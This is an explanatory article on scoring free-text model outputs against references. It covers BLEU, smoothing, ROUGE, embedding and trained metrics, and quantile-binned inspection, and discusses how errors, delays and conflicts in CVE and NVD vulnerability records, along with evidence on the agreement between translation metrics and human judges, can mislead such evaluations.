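# Finding model failures in free-text tasks with similarity scores and score-binned inspection

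## Judging free text against a reference

A security team finds signs of an intrusion on its Microsoft Exchange mail server and asks a language model for a response plan. A usable plan might start with Microsoft's patch, or it might disconnect the server from the network first and patch it later. Several different plans would work, but most would not, and no answer key lists the good ones.

When a question has one right answer, such as the catalogue number of a known software flaw, a program can check a model's output against a hard label, a recorded verdict such as correct or incorrect. Translations, summaries and other free text usually have no hard label, so researchers use a reference, which is a text that people accept as a good answer to the same input. A reference-based metric, which may be a short formula or a trained model, then scores each output by its similarity to the reference.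 In security work, the reference can come from an authoritative source, such as an advisory by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used similarity scores to decide which outputs people should read. The study tested 15 models on 28 tasks in cyber threat intelligence, which is the gathering and interpreting of evidence about attackers and their methods. It scored seven of the tasks, including the drafting of defensive playbooks, with BLEU, a metric that measures how much wording an output shares with a reference text. On playbooks, the models scored between 0.476 and 0.586 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.586 does not mean that 59% of the playbooks were right, or that a typical playbook was 59% right. What the score shows about failure depends on how failure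 is defined.

### Three meanings of failure

An output may merely differ from the reference, or it may contain a substantive error, such as a patch for the wrong version of the server. It may also harm the person who relies on it. A similarity metric measures only how much the output differs from the reference.

*Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2021), a paper on natural language generation (NLG), gives a useful definition for errors of substance. It treats an error as a countable thing that went wrong in the text, judged against the input data, an outside source of knowledge or the purpose of the text. Finding one requires knowledge of the subject. Some errors depend on the text's purpose. For example, a formal tone is an error only if the task was to write informally.

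How much harm an output does depends on what happens after the model has finished. Suppose a plan copies an advisory word for word but names the wrong patch, so it is very similar to the reference despite a substantive error. If the installer won't run and an engineer looks up the right file, the team has lost a few minutes. A plan that faithfully follows an outdated advisory also matches its reference, but it may leave the server open to attack. Van Miltenburg and colleagues describe a similar problem with inputs, where even a perfect system will write a false report if the match record credits a player with one goal instead of three. A reference can contain the same sort of mistake, and an output that repeats it then gets a higher similarity score.

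### How BLEU works

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues designed BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", at IBM to evaluate machine translation (*BLEU*, 2002). Human evaluations could take weeks or months, while developers changed their systems daily and wanted to know the same day whether a change had helped. BLEU is based on the premise that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. It computes this closeness in three steps.

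The first step counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each *n* from 1 to 4, the metric takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. This share is the precision. A plain count would be easy to fool: against the reference "the cat is on the mat", an output that consists of the word "the" seven times has a precision of 7/7. Papineni and colleagues therefore clip the count. A word or phrase earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, and since "the" occurs there twice, the precision drops to 2/7. In symbols, for one output and one reference,

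$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min(\text{count of } g \text{ in output},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in reference})}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in output}}$$

where *g* runs over the distinct n-grams of the output.

Long runs of words match far less often than single words, so precision falls steeply as *n* grows, roughly exponentially in the BLEU paper's data. An ordinary average would mostly reflect the single-word precision. BLEU therefore uses the geometric mean, multiplying the four precisions and taking the fourth root.

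The last step deals with length. The two-word output "of the" would have perfect precision against almost any long English sentence. BLEU multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty, which depends on the output's length *c* and the reference's length *r*:

$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

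Long outputs need no separate penalty, because surplus words already lower the precisions. Recall, the share of the reference's words that the output contains, would have been a more obvious way to penalize short outputs. Papineni and colleagues rejected it because BLEU allows several references per sentence. If three translators wrote "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the output with the highest recall across all three would be "I always invariably perpetually do".

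### A wrong plan and a sound one

A reference line from a response plan might read "apply the patch and restart the exchange server". One model writes "do not apply the patch and restart the exchange server", which reverses the instruction. Another writes "install the update then reboot exchange", which gives the same instruction in other words.

| | "do not apply the patch and restart the exchange server" | "install the update then reboot exchange" |
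|---|---|---|
| One-word precision | 8/10 | 2/6 |
| Two-word precision | 7/9 | 0/5 |
| Three-word precision | 6/8 | 0/4 |
| Four-word precision | 5/7 | 0/3 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.72 |
| BLEU | 0.76 | 0 |

The reversed instruction contains the whole reference, so every n-gram matches except those that include "do" or "not". Its four precisions multiply to 1/3, and the fourth root of 1/3 is about 0.76. The paraphrase shares only the words "the" and "exchange" with the reference, and no two-word sequence, so its precisions multiply to zero.

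These two sentences are a deliberately extreme pair. In a plan of several hundred words, a single "not" would move the score even less, though a sound paraphrase of that length would probably match some phrases by chance. Papineni and colleagues gave a milder example of the effect, in which an output with the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" scores much lower if every reference has "economy of East Asia". To guard against this, they used several references by translators with different styles and scored a whole test set, so that bad luck on one sentence would cancel out against good luck on another. They warned that scores on individual sentences would often differ from human judgments.

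Neither safeguard is fully available to a security team, because an advisory normally supplies only one wording and the team has to score outputs one at a time to find the failed ones.

### Smoothing, and one output versus a test set

If any one of the four precisions is zero, their product is zero, however many single words match. The documentation for NLTK's *BLEU Score*, a module in a Python library for language processing, shows this behavior and offers smoothing functions that avoid it by replacing the zero counts with small positive numbers.

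The numbers used for smoothing are fairly arbitrary. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared seven formulas, three of which give the paraphrase above quite different scores. Replacing each zero count with 0.1, a value they chose by trial, gives 0.03. The toolkit of the US standards agency NIST replaces successive zeros with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which gives 0.07. An older formula adds one to the matches and to the totals for runs of two or more words, which gives 0.16. All seven formulas brought single-sentence scores closer to human judgments. But with any of them, the paraphrase still scores far below the reversed instruction, which stays at 0.76, or rises to 0.78 under the add-one formula. Smoothing can still separate outputs that would otherwise tie at zero.

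Whole test sets rarely need smoothing, since some output will nearly always contain a four-word match. To score a test set, BLEU adds up the matches and the n-grams across all outputs, then computes one set of precisions and one brevity penalty from the totals, rather than averaging the outputs' scores. If the two outputs above are treated as a test set, the pooled precisions are 10/16, 7/14, 6/12 and 5/10. The outputs have 16 words in total, as do their two copies of the reference, so the brevity penalty has no effect. The test set scores 0.53, while the average of the two separate scores is 0.38.

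Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, explain the gap with a simplified BLEU that has only one precision. Let output *i* have $m_i$ matches among $w_i$ n-grams. The two ways of combining *N* outputs are then

$$\text{pooled} = \frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} \cdot \frac{m_i}{w_i} \qquad\qquad \text{averaged} = \sum_i \frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{m_i}{w_i}$$

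Pooling weights each output by its length, while averaging weights all outputs equally. On 492 sets of translations from a 2023 evaluation campaign, the mean score was 0.29 with pooling and 0.39 with averaging, and the two scores had a correlation of only 0.48.

That correlation is suspiciously low. Cavalin and colleagues also drew 1,000 random resamples from each test set, computed pooled BLEU on each one and took the mean. This mean should be close to the ordinary pooled score, since it uses the same formula on the same outputs, but it correlated with that score at 0.53 and with the averaged scores at 0.95. Length weighting does not obviously explain this, and the computation may contain an error. Either way, the algebra holds, and a respectable BLEU for a test set is weak evidence of the quality of any particular output in it. Researchers still compute BLEU for single outputs. *TensorBLEU*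 (2025), for example, describes a fast implementation that scores each sentence separately during model training.

BLEU scores also depend on the settings used to compute them. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) lists the number of references, the smoothing and, above all, the tokenization, which is the rule for splitting text into words. Post scored the same translations under several common tokenization rules and found differences of up to 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, more than the gains many papers reported. Adding a second reference raised one English–Finnish system's score from 22.04 to 25.25. To address this, Post released SacreBLEU, a tool that applies its own tokenization and prints a record of the settings. Anyone ranking outputs within a single study also needs to fix and record the settings, because changing the tokenization may not shift all scores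 equally. One tokenizer may keep an identifier such as CVE-2023-23397 whole while another splits it at the hyphens, so an output with many such identifiers will move up or down in the ranking when the tokenizer changes.

### ROUGE, embedding metrics and trained metrics

ROUGE, which researchers use mainly for summaries, turns BLEU's question around and asks how much of the reference the output contains. As Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, define it, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 are the shares of the reference's single words and word pairs that occur in the output. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. By these definitions "do not apply the patch and restart the exchange server" scores a perfect 1 on all three, since nothing from the reference is missing. The paraphrase scores 0.25, 0 and 0.25. (Many tools combine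 recall with precision, which would bring the reversed instruction down a little.)

Embedding metrics compare vectors that represent meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a token, which is a word or a piece of one, and tokens with related uses get similar lists. BERTScore, introduced by Zhang and colleagues, takes its embeddings from models such as BERT, which adjust each list to the surrounding sentence. It pairs every token in the reference with the most similar token in the output and averages the similarities to obtain a recall *R*. Pairing in the other direction gives a precision *P*, and the final score is 2*PR*/(*P*+*R*). In the paper's motivating example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because exact matching can't connect "foreign" with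 "imported". An embedding metric can connect related words, so it should also score the Exchange paraphrase more fairly. It is less certain to detect negation, because every word of the reference still has an identical match in the reversed instruction, and the basic formula gives "not" no more weight than any other token.

Trained metrics learn from human grades. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, built one from a multilingual language model that takes the source sentence, the output and the reference as input. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes its training as regression on the scores that human judges gave translations in earlier evaluation campaigns. A variant leaves out the reference. A recent metric of this type, in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), uses Google's Gemma 3 model and accepts the source, a reference or both. References are still useful,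 though, and Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) include "References Still Help" in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. For response plans, the obstacle is training data. Translation researchers have years of graded sentences, but a security team would first need experts to grade many plans. Zhang and colleagues also caution that trained metrics may carry over poorly to new domains.

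### Quantile bins

Every metric gives one score per instance, where an instance is a task input, the model's output and the reference. The scores rarely spread evenly from 0 to 1. Single-output BLEU scores in particular tend to cluster near 0 when a task allows many wordings. This uneven spread affects how one should divide the outputs into groups, or strata, for inspection.

Equal-width bins divide the score scale into equal intervals. Quantile bins sort all instances by score and put the same number into each bin. Meng and colleagues used bins that each held 5% of the instances, so 10,000 instances would fall into 20 bins of 500. Ten invented scores, divided into five bins each way, show the difference.

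| Bin | Quantile bins: scores | Equal-width bins: interval and scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.00, 0.02 | 0.0–0.2: 0.00, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.03, 0.05 | 0.2–0.4: 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.07, 0.09 | 0.4–0.6: 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.14, 0.22 | 0.6–0.8: 0.76 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.41, 0.76 | 0.8–1.0: none |

Someone who reads one output from each quantile bin reads five, and each represents two instances. With equal-width bins, they read four, one of which represents seven instances while the others represent only themselves. Quantile bins therefore spread the reading more evenly over the outputs. However, a quantile bin may cover a wide range of scores, as the highest one does here, and outputs scoring 0.41 and 0.76 may have little in common.

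A quantile bin also shows only how a plan ranks within the set. There would be a lowest 5% even if every plan were excellent, so the boundary between two bins doesn't separate good plans from bad ones. In the threat-intelligence procedure, people therefore read a few instances from each bin and mark them as failed or passed, and most of the other instances get their labels from how their scores compare with those of the marked ones.

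The bins depend only on the order of the scores, so a change to the metric that preserves the order leaves them as they were. For example, BERTScore's raw scores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues rescale them linearly to make them easier to read, and every instance stays in the same bin. Smoothing BLEU can change the bins because it can separate outputs that would otherwise tie at zero. If 300 of 1,000 outputs score exactly zero without smoothing and each bin holds 50 instances, the lowest six bins contain only zeros, and the sorting program's tie-breaking rule decides which of those outputs goes in which bin.

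### Why people still read outputs

A security team can learn from a low score that a plan differs from the advisory, but not whether the plan is wrong, how it is wrong or whether other plans are wrong in the same way. Van Miltenburg and colleagues make the same point about text generation in general. Metrics and many human rating scales estimate average quality along a few broad dimensions, and reveal little about the worst outputs or the kinds of error that lower a rating. The researchers cite a competition in which systems with similar human ratings behaved very differently. Programs can catch some kinds of error, but someone has to read the text to find and report others.

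Researchers seldom report the errors in their systems' output. Van Miltenburg and colleagues reviewed the papers from three language generation conferences, held in 2010, 2015 and 2020, and found 71 that presented a system producing text. They counted how many included an error analysis, meaning that someone identified the errors in a sample of outputs, sorted them into categories and reported how often each occurred. None of the 16 papers from 2010 included one, compared with 1 of 20 from 2015 and 4 of 35 (11%) from 2020. More than half of the 71 papers did not mention any errors in their system's output. Other researchers later found an error analysis in about 23% of papers from three 2021 conferences, two of which had a broader scope.

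In *Barriers and enabling factors for error analysis in NLG research*, the same group asked researchers for their reasons. Seventy-two people responded, though not to every question. Those who had carried out an error analysis said the main difficulty was resources, chiefly time. They also found it hard to devise good error categories and to get different readers to apply them in the same way. Still, 22 of 23 said they would consider doing it again. People who volunteer for a survey on error analysis probably think better of it than most of their colleagues do, so this enthusiasm may not be typical, but the complaint about time is easy to believe.

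When there isn't time to read every output, the choice of which to read matters a great deal. Van Miltenburg and colleagues list three options: choose outputs at random, choose those from inputs known to be difficult, or choose by score. Random selection gives the least biased picture of how a system performs. Selecting low-scoring outputs may find errors faster, if errors are concentrated at the low end. The ten invented scores above include 0.00 for the Exchange paraphrase and 0.76 for the Exchange output that reversed the instruction. A reader who opened only the lowest bin would spend time on a sound plan and miss the one that told the team not to patch.

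## Vulnerability records as the authority: errors, delays and conflicts

The reversed Exchange instruction scored well because BLEU measures meaning poorly, but even a perfect metric will give misleading scores if the advisory is wrong or out of date. Meng and colleagues took references from authoritative sources such as CISA advisories and public vulnerability records, so errors in those sources could cause errors in the study's failure labels.

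### Who writes the records

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue of known software flaws, each identified by a number. The MITRE Corporation runs it under CISA's sponsorship. MITRE and a network of authorized vendors and researchers assign the numbers and publish the records. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, each record must describe the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code, but information about a fix is optional. After publication, a record's publisher may rewrite the description or split one number into several, and a vendor may dispute that the flaw exists.

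NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies new CVE records, usually within an hour. Analysts then "enrich" some of them, using only public information. They classify the weakness, check or assign a severity score, and list the affected products and versions in machine-readable form.

In a vendor advisory, the company that makes the product typically tells customers which versions have the flaw and what to install, and it can revise the advisory as it learns more. This makes an advisory the most natural reference for a response plan. CVE records and NVD entries suit narrower questions, such as which versions are vulnerable or how severe a flaw is.

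A record's scope can also cause trouble, because some records cover several flaws under one number. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for September include a plan to strictly require one number per flaw. Until then, a plan for dealing with a vulnerability may look incomplete if it fully covers one flaw but the record describes three.

### How often the sources disagree

*Towards the Detection of Inconsistencies in Public Security Vulnerability Reports* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) compared the vulnerable software versions listed in NVD entries with those in CVE summaries and in reports on five security websites. Administrators look up these versions to decide whether a system needs a patch. The researchers collected 78,296 CVE numbers from January 1999 to March 2018, along with 70,569 outside reports.

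CVE summaries and about a third of the outside reports are free text, so the researchers built a tool to extract the versions. One model labels each word as a software name, a version or neither, and uses the context to exclude versions that are not vulnerable. Another model pairs each version with the right product. The tool then converts ranges into lists, so that "1.4 and earlier" becomes every release up to 1.4 listed in a NIST directory, and compares each list with the one in the NVD.

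Only 59.82% of the reports and summaries listed exactly the same versions as the NVD for every product compared. The share rose to 90.05% when one list only had to contain the other. So in roughly 30% of cases, one source listed more versions than the other, and in the remaining 10%, each listed versions that the other lacked.

The tool's mistakes explain little of the disagreement. On a hand-labeled sample, the exact-match rate for memory-corruption flaws was 46.3% with the human labels and 45.9% with the tool's. For the other twelve types of flaw, the rates were 62.0% and 61.0%.

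A mismatch between sources doesn't show which one is wrong. To find out, Dong and colleagues picked seven flaws with conflicting records and tested 185 software versions by reading the code and attempting the attacks. They found 64 vulnerable versions, 12 of which no source had listed. Because the flaws were chosen for their conflicting records, the results can't show how often the NVD is wrong overall, but they do show that a reference can be badly wrong.

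One of the seven was a flaw in libsndfile, an audio library. The NVD, the CVE summary and four other sources all listed a single vulnerable version, but the researchers found eleven. Suppose a task asks for the vulnerable versions and scores answers by F1, which combines precision and recall as BERTScore does. Against the NVD entry, a model that correctly names all eleven has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/11, so its F1 is 0.17, while a model that repeats the NVD's error scores 1. The six sources may have shared the error because such sources draw on one another. For example, the CVE team writes its summaries from outside reports, and the NVD starts from the CVE record.

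Some conflicts came from typing errors, such as version 0.2.2 in the NVD where two other sources had 0.22, and others came from neglect. In a random sample of 5,000 CVE numbers with conflicting versions, 66.3% of the NVD entries had never changed since their creation. For most of these, at least one of the conflicting reports was already public when NIST created the entry, so the entry was incomplete from the start.

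*Cleaning the NVD* (2020) cites an earlier finding that roughly 25% of the entries for Google Chrome flaws had the wrong Chrome version. *Vulnerability Aspects Extraction and Discrepancies Detection across Heterogeneous Threat Intelligence* compares four databases, including the NVD, and finds conflicts over versions, root cause, attack vector and impact. The last three may matter more for a response plan, because the right way to contain an attack depends on how it gets in.

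### Delays in 2025 and 2026

Agreement between the NVD and other sources had been improving for about two years by the end of the period that Dong and colleagues studied. But the NVD's contract for analysts lapsed in February 2024, and enrichment almost stopped. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) puts the backlog at about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 and more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. The backlog grew even though analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year.

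NIST (2026) announced in April that it would no longer try to enrich every record. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in software that the federal government uses or in certain critical software. Other records still appear in the database but have no scheduled date for enrichment. NIST also moved backlogged records from before March 2026 into this unscheduled group. The number of new flaws has kept rising. In May the inspector general projected more than 60,000 for the year, and by mid-November the count had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

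Enrichment has sometimes been late even for prioritized flaws. The Office of Inspector General examined 226 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited and found that enrichment took more than one weekday for 34% of them. The evaluators chose that limit themselves, though NIST has since adopted a similar target. Waits have been longer for open-source software. ITPro's *The CVE system isn't working* cites a count of 1,552 open-source flaws disclosed in 2025, of which 64% had no NVD severity score. On average, scoring came more than six weeks after disclosure.

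A stale entry is harder to notice than a missing one, because the evaluator can see when there is no reference. NIST used to reanalyze every enriched record that later changed, but now does so only if it knows that the change materially affects its own data. An entry can therefore combine a new description with an old list of products. NIST labels such entries "Modified After Enrichment" (*Vulnerability Status*), so evaluators can filter them out.

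Records can also change years after publication. RogoLabs' *CVE Update Analysis Report* covers 301,671 CVE records and finds a median of 1,268 days (about three and a half years) between publication and a metadata update. Many of those updates may be clerical, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the substance changes. But it suggests that an evaluator can't treat a record as final after a few weeks.

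Experts may also disagree about severity scores, even when they have the same information. The Office of Inspector General had pairs of its own specialists rate 69 flaws under the standard scoring system, and the two specialists chose the same set of ratings for only 8. Different ratings can produce the same final score, so agreement on the score itself may have been somewhat higher. NIST responded that its analysts train for months and that a colleague checks every score. Still, a model that disagrees with an NVD severity score may be no further from it than a second expert would be.

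### Conflicting sources and model failures

Conflicts between sources cause problems for models as well as for evaluators. Meng and colleagues sorted failures into three broad classes. For general-purpose models, the largest class was contradictory knowledge (errors that arise when sources disagree), at 35.93%. For specialized security agents, contradictory knowledge accounted for 26.35%, compared with 31.05% for constrained generalization (difficulty with unfamiliar threats). They calculated these shares over their whole dataset, and one instance can belong to several classes.

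The most common problem within contradictory knowledge was conflicting reports about an attack, at 25.44% for general models and 18.77% for agents. Conflicts between outdated and recent evidence came next, at 17.53% and 9.66%.

Some of these are clearly model failures. In one example from the study, an agent read several reports on the same incident and linked it to two different groups of attackers. But a model may also follow a sound source that differs from the one used for the reference. Some analysts call a piece of malware PlugX and others call it Korplug, so an output that uses a different name from the reference loses n-gram matches without containing an error. Meng and colleagues identified failure types by comparing outputs with references, so the 35.93% may include some such outputs. To distinguish them from model failures, someone would have to check the reference as well as the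 output.

### An advisory that changes

Suppose a vendor has no patch yet and advises customers to "block the url pattern and restart the exchange server". An evaluator saves this line as the reference. A week later the vendor releases a patch and changes the line to "install the security update and restart the exchange server". One model gives the old advice, another gives the new advice, and a third mixes them into the meaningless "install the url pattern and restart the exchange server". Their BLEU scores depend on which version of the advisory is used as the reference.

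| Output | Old advisory | New advisory | Both as references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old advice | 1 | 0.47 | 1 |
| New advice | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| Garbled advice | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The new advice matches the saved reference on 6 of 9 single words, 4 of 8 word pairs, 3 of 7 three-word runs and 2 of 6 four-word runs. Its score is 0.47, well below the scores of both the outdated answer and the meaningless one. In a long plan with only one changed step, the gap would be much smaller, but the outdated answer would still score higher.

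One wrong verdict can affect many outputs when an evaluator uses a few human verdicts to label the rest by score. If a reader marks the new advice as failed after comparing it with the saved reference, other up-to-date answers with similar scores may also be marked as failed without anyone reading them.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is for the evaluator to save each source with its retrieval time and compare each output with the version that was current when the model answered. This is easy for CVE records because the CVE Program's *CVE List V5* offers downloadable files that refresh about every seven minutes. Vendor advisories usually need an archive of their own. The evaluator should rely on the retrieval time rather than the date in the record, which may be wrong. Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*,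 reported that MITRE plans to retire the system responsible in 2027.

Dating the records means that someone has to keep watching for revisions and rescore the affected outputs. Rescoring can move other outputs into different quantile bins. Dating also doesn't help with errors that nobody has corrected, such as the one in the libsndfile entry.

Using several references helps when two sound advisories differ, because an output can then score well by following either one. It works poorly when one advisory is outdated. With both versions of the Exchange advisory as references, the old and new answers both score 1, and the garbled answer rises to 0.92 because its matches with both versions count. Scoring an output against each reference separately and keeping the higher score would prevent matches from being combined, but the garbled answer would still score 0.86.

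Every instance also needs the same number of references, because adding a second reference can raise the BLEU score of the same output, as it did in Post's experiment. If well-documented flaws have three references and obscure ones have one, the lowest bins will tend to fill with obscure flaws, regardless of how good the answers are.

An evaluator might instead merge the sources to get a better reference. Dong and colleagues tried this with the seven flaws they tested by hand. Taking the majority view reduced the number of falsely listed versions but missed more of the vulnerable ones. For libsndfile, it found only one of the eleven vulnerable versions. Taking every version that any source listed gave 30, all eleven plus 19 that were not vulnerable. The longer list is probably safer for patching, but a correct answer would be marked down against either list.

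The remaining option is to let readers record "reference at fault" as well as pass or fail. The evaluator would then leave that instance out of the failure count until someone repaired the reference, and would not use it to label other outputs. Readers would have to be able to tell when an official source is wrong, and checking can be slow. Three security researchers took four months to check the 185 versions. Comparing the reference with the vendor's current advisory is much faster and would catch most stale references, but not an error that all the sources share.

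The verdict on an output also depends on whether anyone has reason to doubt the reference. A low score may prompt a reader to check the advisory again, but an output that copies a faulty advisory scores in the top bin and looks correct. Evaluators can find some of these cases by checking a random sample of references before they score any outputs.

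## Machine translation: does a low score mean a bad translation?

Translation researchers have compared metric scores with human judgments for more than twenty years, mostly using references written by professional translators. Their results show how well scores track quality when the reference is good. Most of this research ranks whole translation systems, but finding failures requires individual outputs with worse errors to get lower scores.

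### Binning by human judgment

Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, reversed the usual binning by splitting translations into equal thirds by human score (bad, average and good) and plotting the BLEU scores in each. The Chinese–English translations came from the 2017 metrics competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where crowdworkers rated each one on a slider from 0 to 100. To even out strict and lenient raters, the organizers converted each rating into a deviation from that worker's average, then averaged the deviations over many workers.

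The good third of translations had distinctly higher BLEU scores than the rest, but the scores of the average and bad thirds overlapped heavily. Translations with very high scores were almost always good because they were nearly identical to the reference. The overlap makes it harder to find failures by inspecting the lowest bins, since a low score can belong to an average translation as well as a bad one.

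Wei then looked for the translations on which BLEU and the raters disagreed most. Good translations with very low BLEU scores were rare, but they included several paraphrases. In one, the reference has two plants that "go from the market" and the output has two factories that "closed". Raters put this translation above average, but its BLEU score was only 0.066.

Some of the bad translations with high scores were very short. For the reference "lanzmann wrote .", one system left the name in Chinese characters and got the verb and the full stop right. Raters judged it far below average, but it scored 0.707. Smoothing explains much of the high score. Adding one to every match count and every total gives precisions of 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 1/1 for runs of one to four words. Their product is 1/4, and the fourth root of 1/4 is 0.707. The output is too short to contain a four-word run, so its perfect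 four-word precision comes entirely from the smoothing.

Other bad translations repeated long phrases. One used "the opening ceremony" three times in a sentence and scored 0.481. Wei attributes such scores to the repetition, but BLEU's clipping limits the credit for repeated phrases. The score probably comes more from word sequences such as "games of yunnan province on the", which also appear in the reference.

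The problem with short outputs should matter little for response plans of several hundred words. Paraphrase should matter more than it did in translation, because a translator must follow a source sentence, while the author of a plan can choose the steps, their order and the wording.

### Whole systems and single sentences

BLEU ranks systems much better than it ranks sentences. For translation into English, Wei cites correlations with human judgment above 0.9 for systems and below 0.5 for single sentences, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. In the 2017 Chinese–English data, BLEU ordered about 88% of system pairs the same way as the human raters.

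Averaging explains most of the difference. Suppose system A is slightly better than system B, so that its translations score 0.02 higher on average. Suppose also that luck with wording moves each single score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.15. On one sentence, A then outscores B only 54% of the time. If the luck is independent from sentence to sentence, its standard deviation in an average over *N* sentences is

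$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With 2,000 sentences that is about 0.003, and A comes out ahead practically every time.

But averaging does not remove systematic bias. BLEU scores agree poorly with human judgments of rule-based translation systems, for example, and the correlation rose when evaluations left those systems out. Wei found closer agreement with human judgments for neural systems than for older statistical ones. A high system-level correlation may therefore depend on which systems the researchers chose to compare.

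### Agreement in 2025 and 2026

WMT's organizers test how well metrics score single outputs by comparing translations of the same source text. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues counted how often a metric and a human rater agreed on which of two translations was better, or on a tie. The 2026 measure is the correlation between differences in metric score and differences in human score. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces the 2026 results for eight translation directions. The 2025 figures below are averages over 14 language pairs.

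| Metric | Systems, 2025 | Single outputs, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Single outputs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spBLEU (BLEU on pieces of words) | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| chrF (runs of characters) | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| Language model as judge (GPT-4.1 in 2025, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026) | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |

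The figures for single outputs can be compared within a year but not between years. In 2025 they were low for every metric. Even the organizers' control metric, which uses only the translation and not the source or a reference, reached 0.494, less than 0.06 below spBLEU. In 2026, spBLEU's correlation was 0.566, so its score differences account for about a third of the variation in human score differences.

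Language models did worse than BLEU on single outputs in 2025 and much better in 2026. The models improved, but the measure and the test texts also changed, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by how well the simple metrics did in 2025 and suggested that the unusually hard, long texts and the wider range of languages might have contributed.

Disagreement between people also limits these figures, because no metric can agree closely with a single rater if other people don't. *Hy-MT3* reports an experiment in which ten annotators each scored 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The ten scores for each translation had a standard deviation of almost 16 points on average. When the annotators chose the better of two translations, they matched an expert-revised consensus based on their own scores only 54.7% of the time on average.

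The more serious limitation for score bins is that WMT compares translations of the same source, while a bin mixes outputs for many sources. A metric could rank each passage's translations correctly and still score every translation of one passage above every translation of another, regardless of quality.

### Expert error marks for Galen's Greek

Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (February 2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each translate 20 passages by Galen, a second-century Greek physician. The study gives both metric and expert scores for all 60 translations, so we can check whether experts also gave low scores to the translations with low metric scores.

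Ten passages came from *On Mixtures*, a theoretical treatise with two published English translations, which served as references. The other ten came from *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds*, a book of recipes for plasters and other remedies. Nobody had translated this book into English, so a team member wrote a reference for each passage.

The experts graded the translations with a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a method in which readers mark each error and record its type and severity. They did not know which model had written which translation. At least two experts reviewed each one and discussed their differences until they agreed. A minor error cost 1 point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25:

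$$\text{score} = 100 - 100 \cdot \frac{n_{\text{minor}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + 25\,n_{\text{critical}}}{\text{number of words}}$$

One of Claude's translations from the drug book had four minor errors and one critical error. These added up to 29 penalty points over roughly 280 words, for a score of 89.8. The researchers counted scores below 87 as failures, a limit they set after inspecting the scores, so this translation passed despite its critical error. When they tried a stricter rule under which any critical error meant failure, the number of failures rose from 12 of the 60 translations to 21.

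The weights are also conventions, and such choices partly determine how severe a failure looks. WMT (2026) deducts 10 points for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one when converting error marks into scores, with no critical category and no division by length. A major error therefore lowers the score by 10 points in a text of any length, whereas with division by length it lowers the score of a 280-word translation of Galen by less than 2.

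### The gap between the two books

The average BLEU score fell 48.6%, from 0.333 for *On Mixtures* to 0.171 for the drug book. The expert score fell 16%, from 95.2 to 79.9. Most of that drop came from passages 8 and 10, which are full of rare mineral and plant names and which all three models translated badly. On passage 8, GPT-5 made 13 critical errors and scored 0.

Zainaldin and colleagues repeated the comparison without these two passages and without passage 3, which had also given the models trouble. The drug book's expert average rose to 93.1, only 2.1 points below *On Mixtures*. The BLEU gap was almost unchanged at 47.4%.

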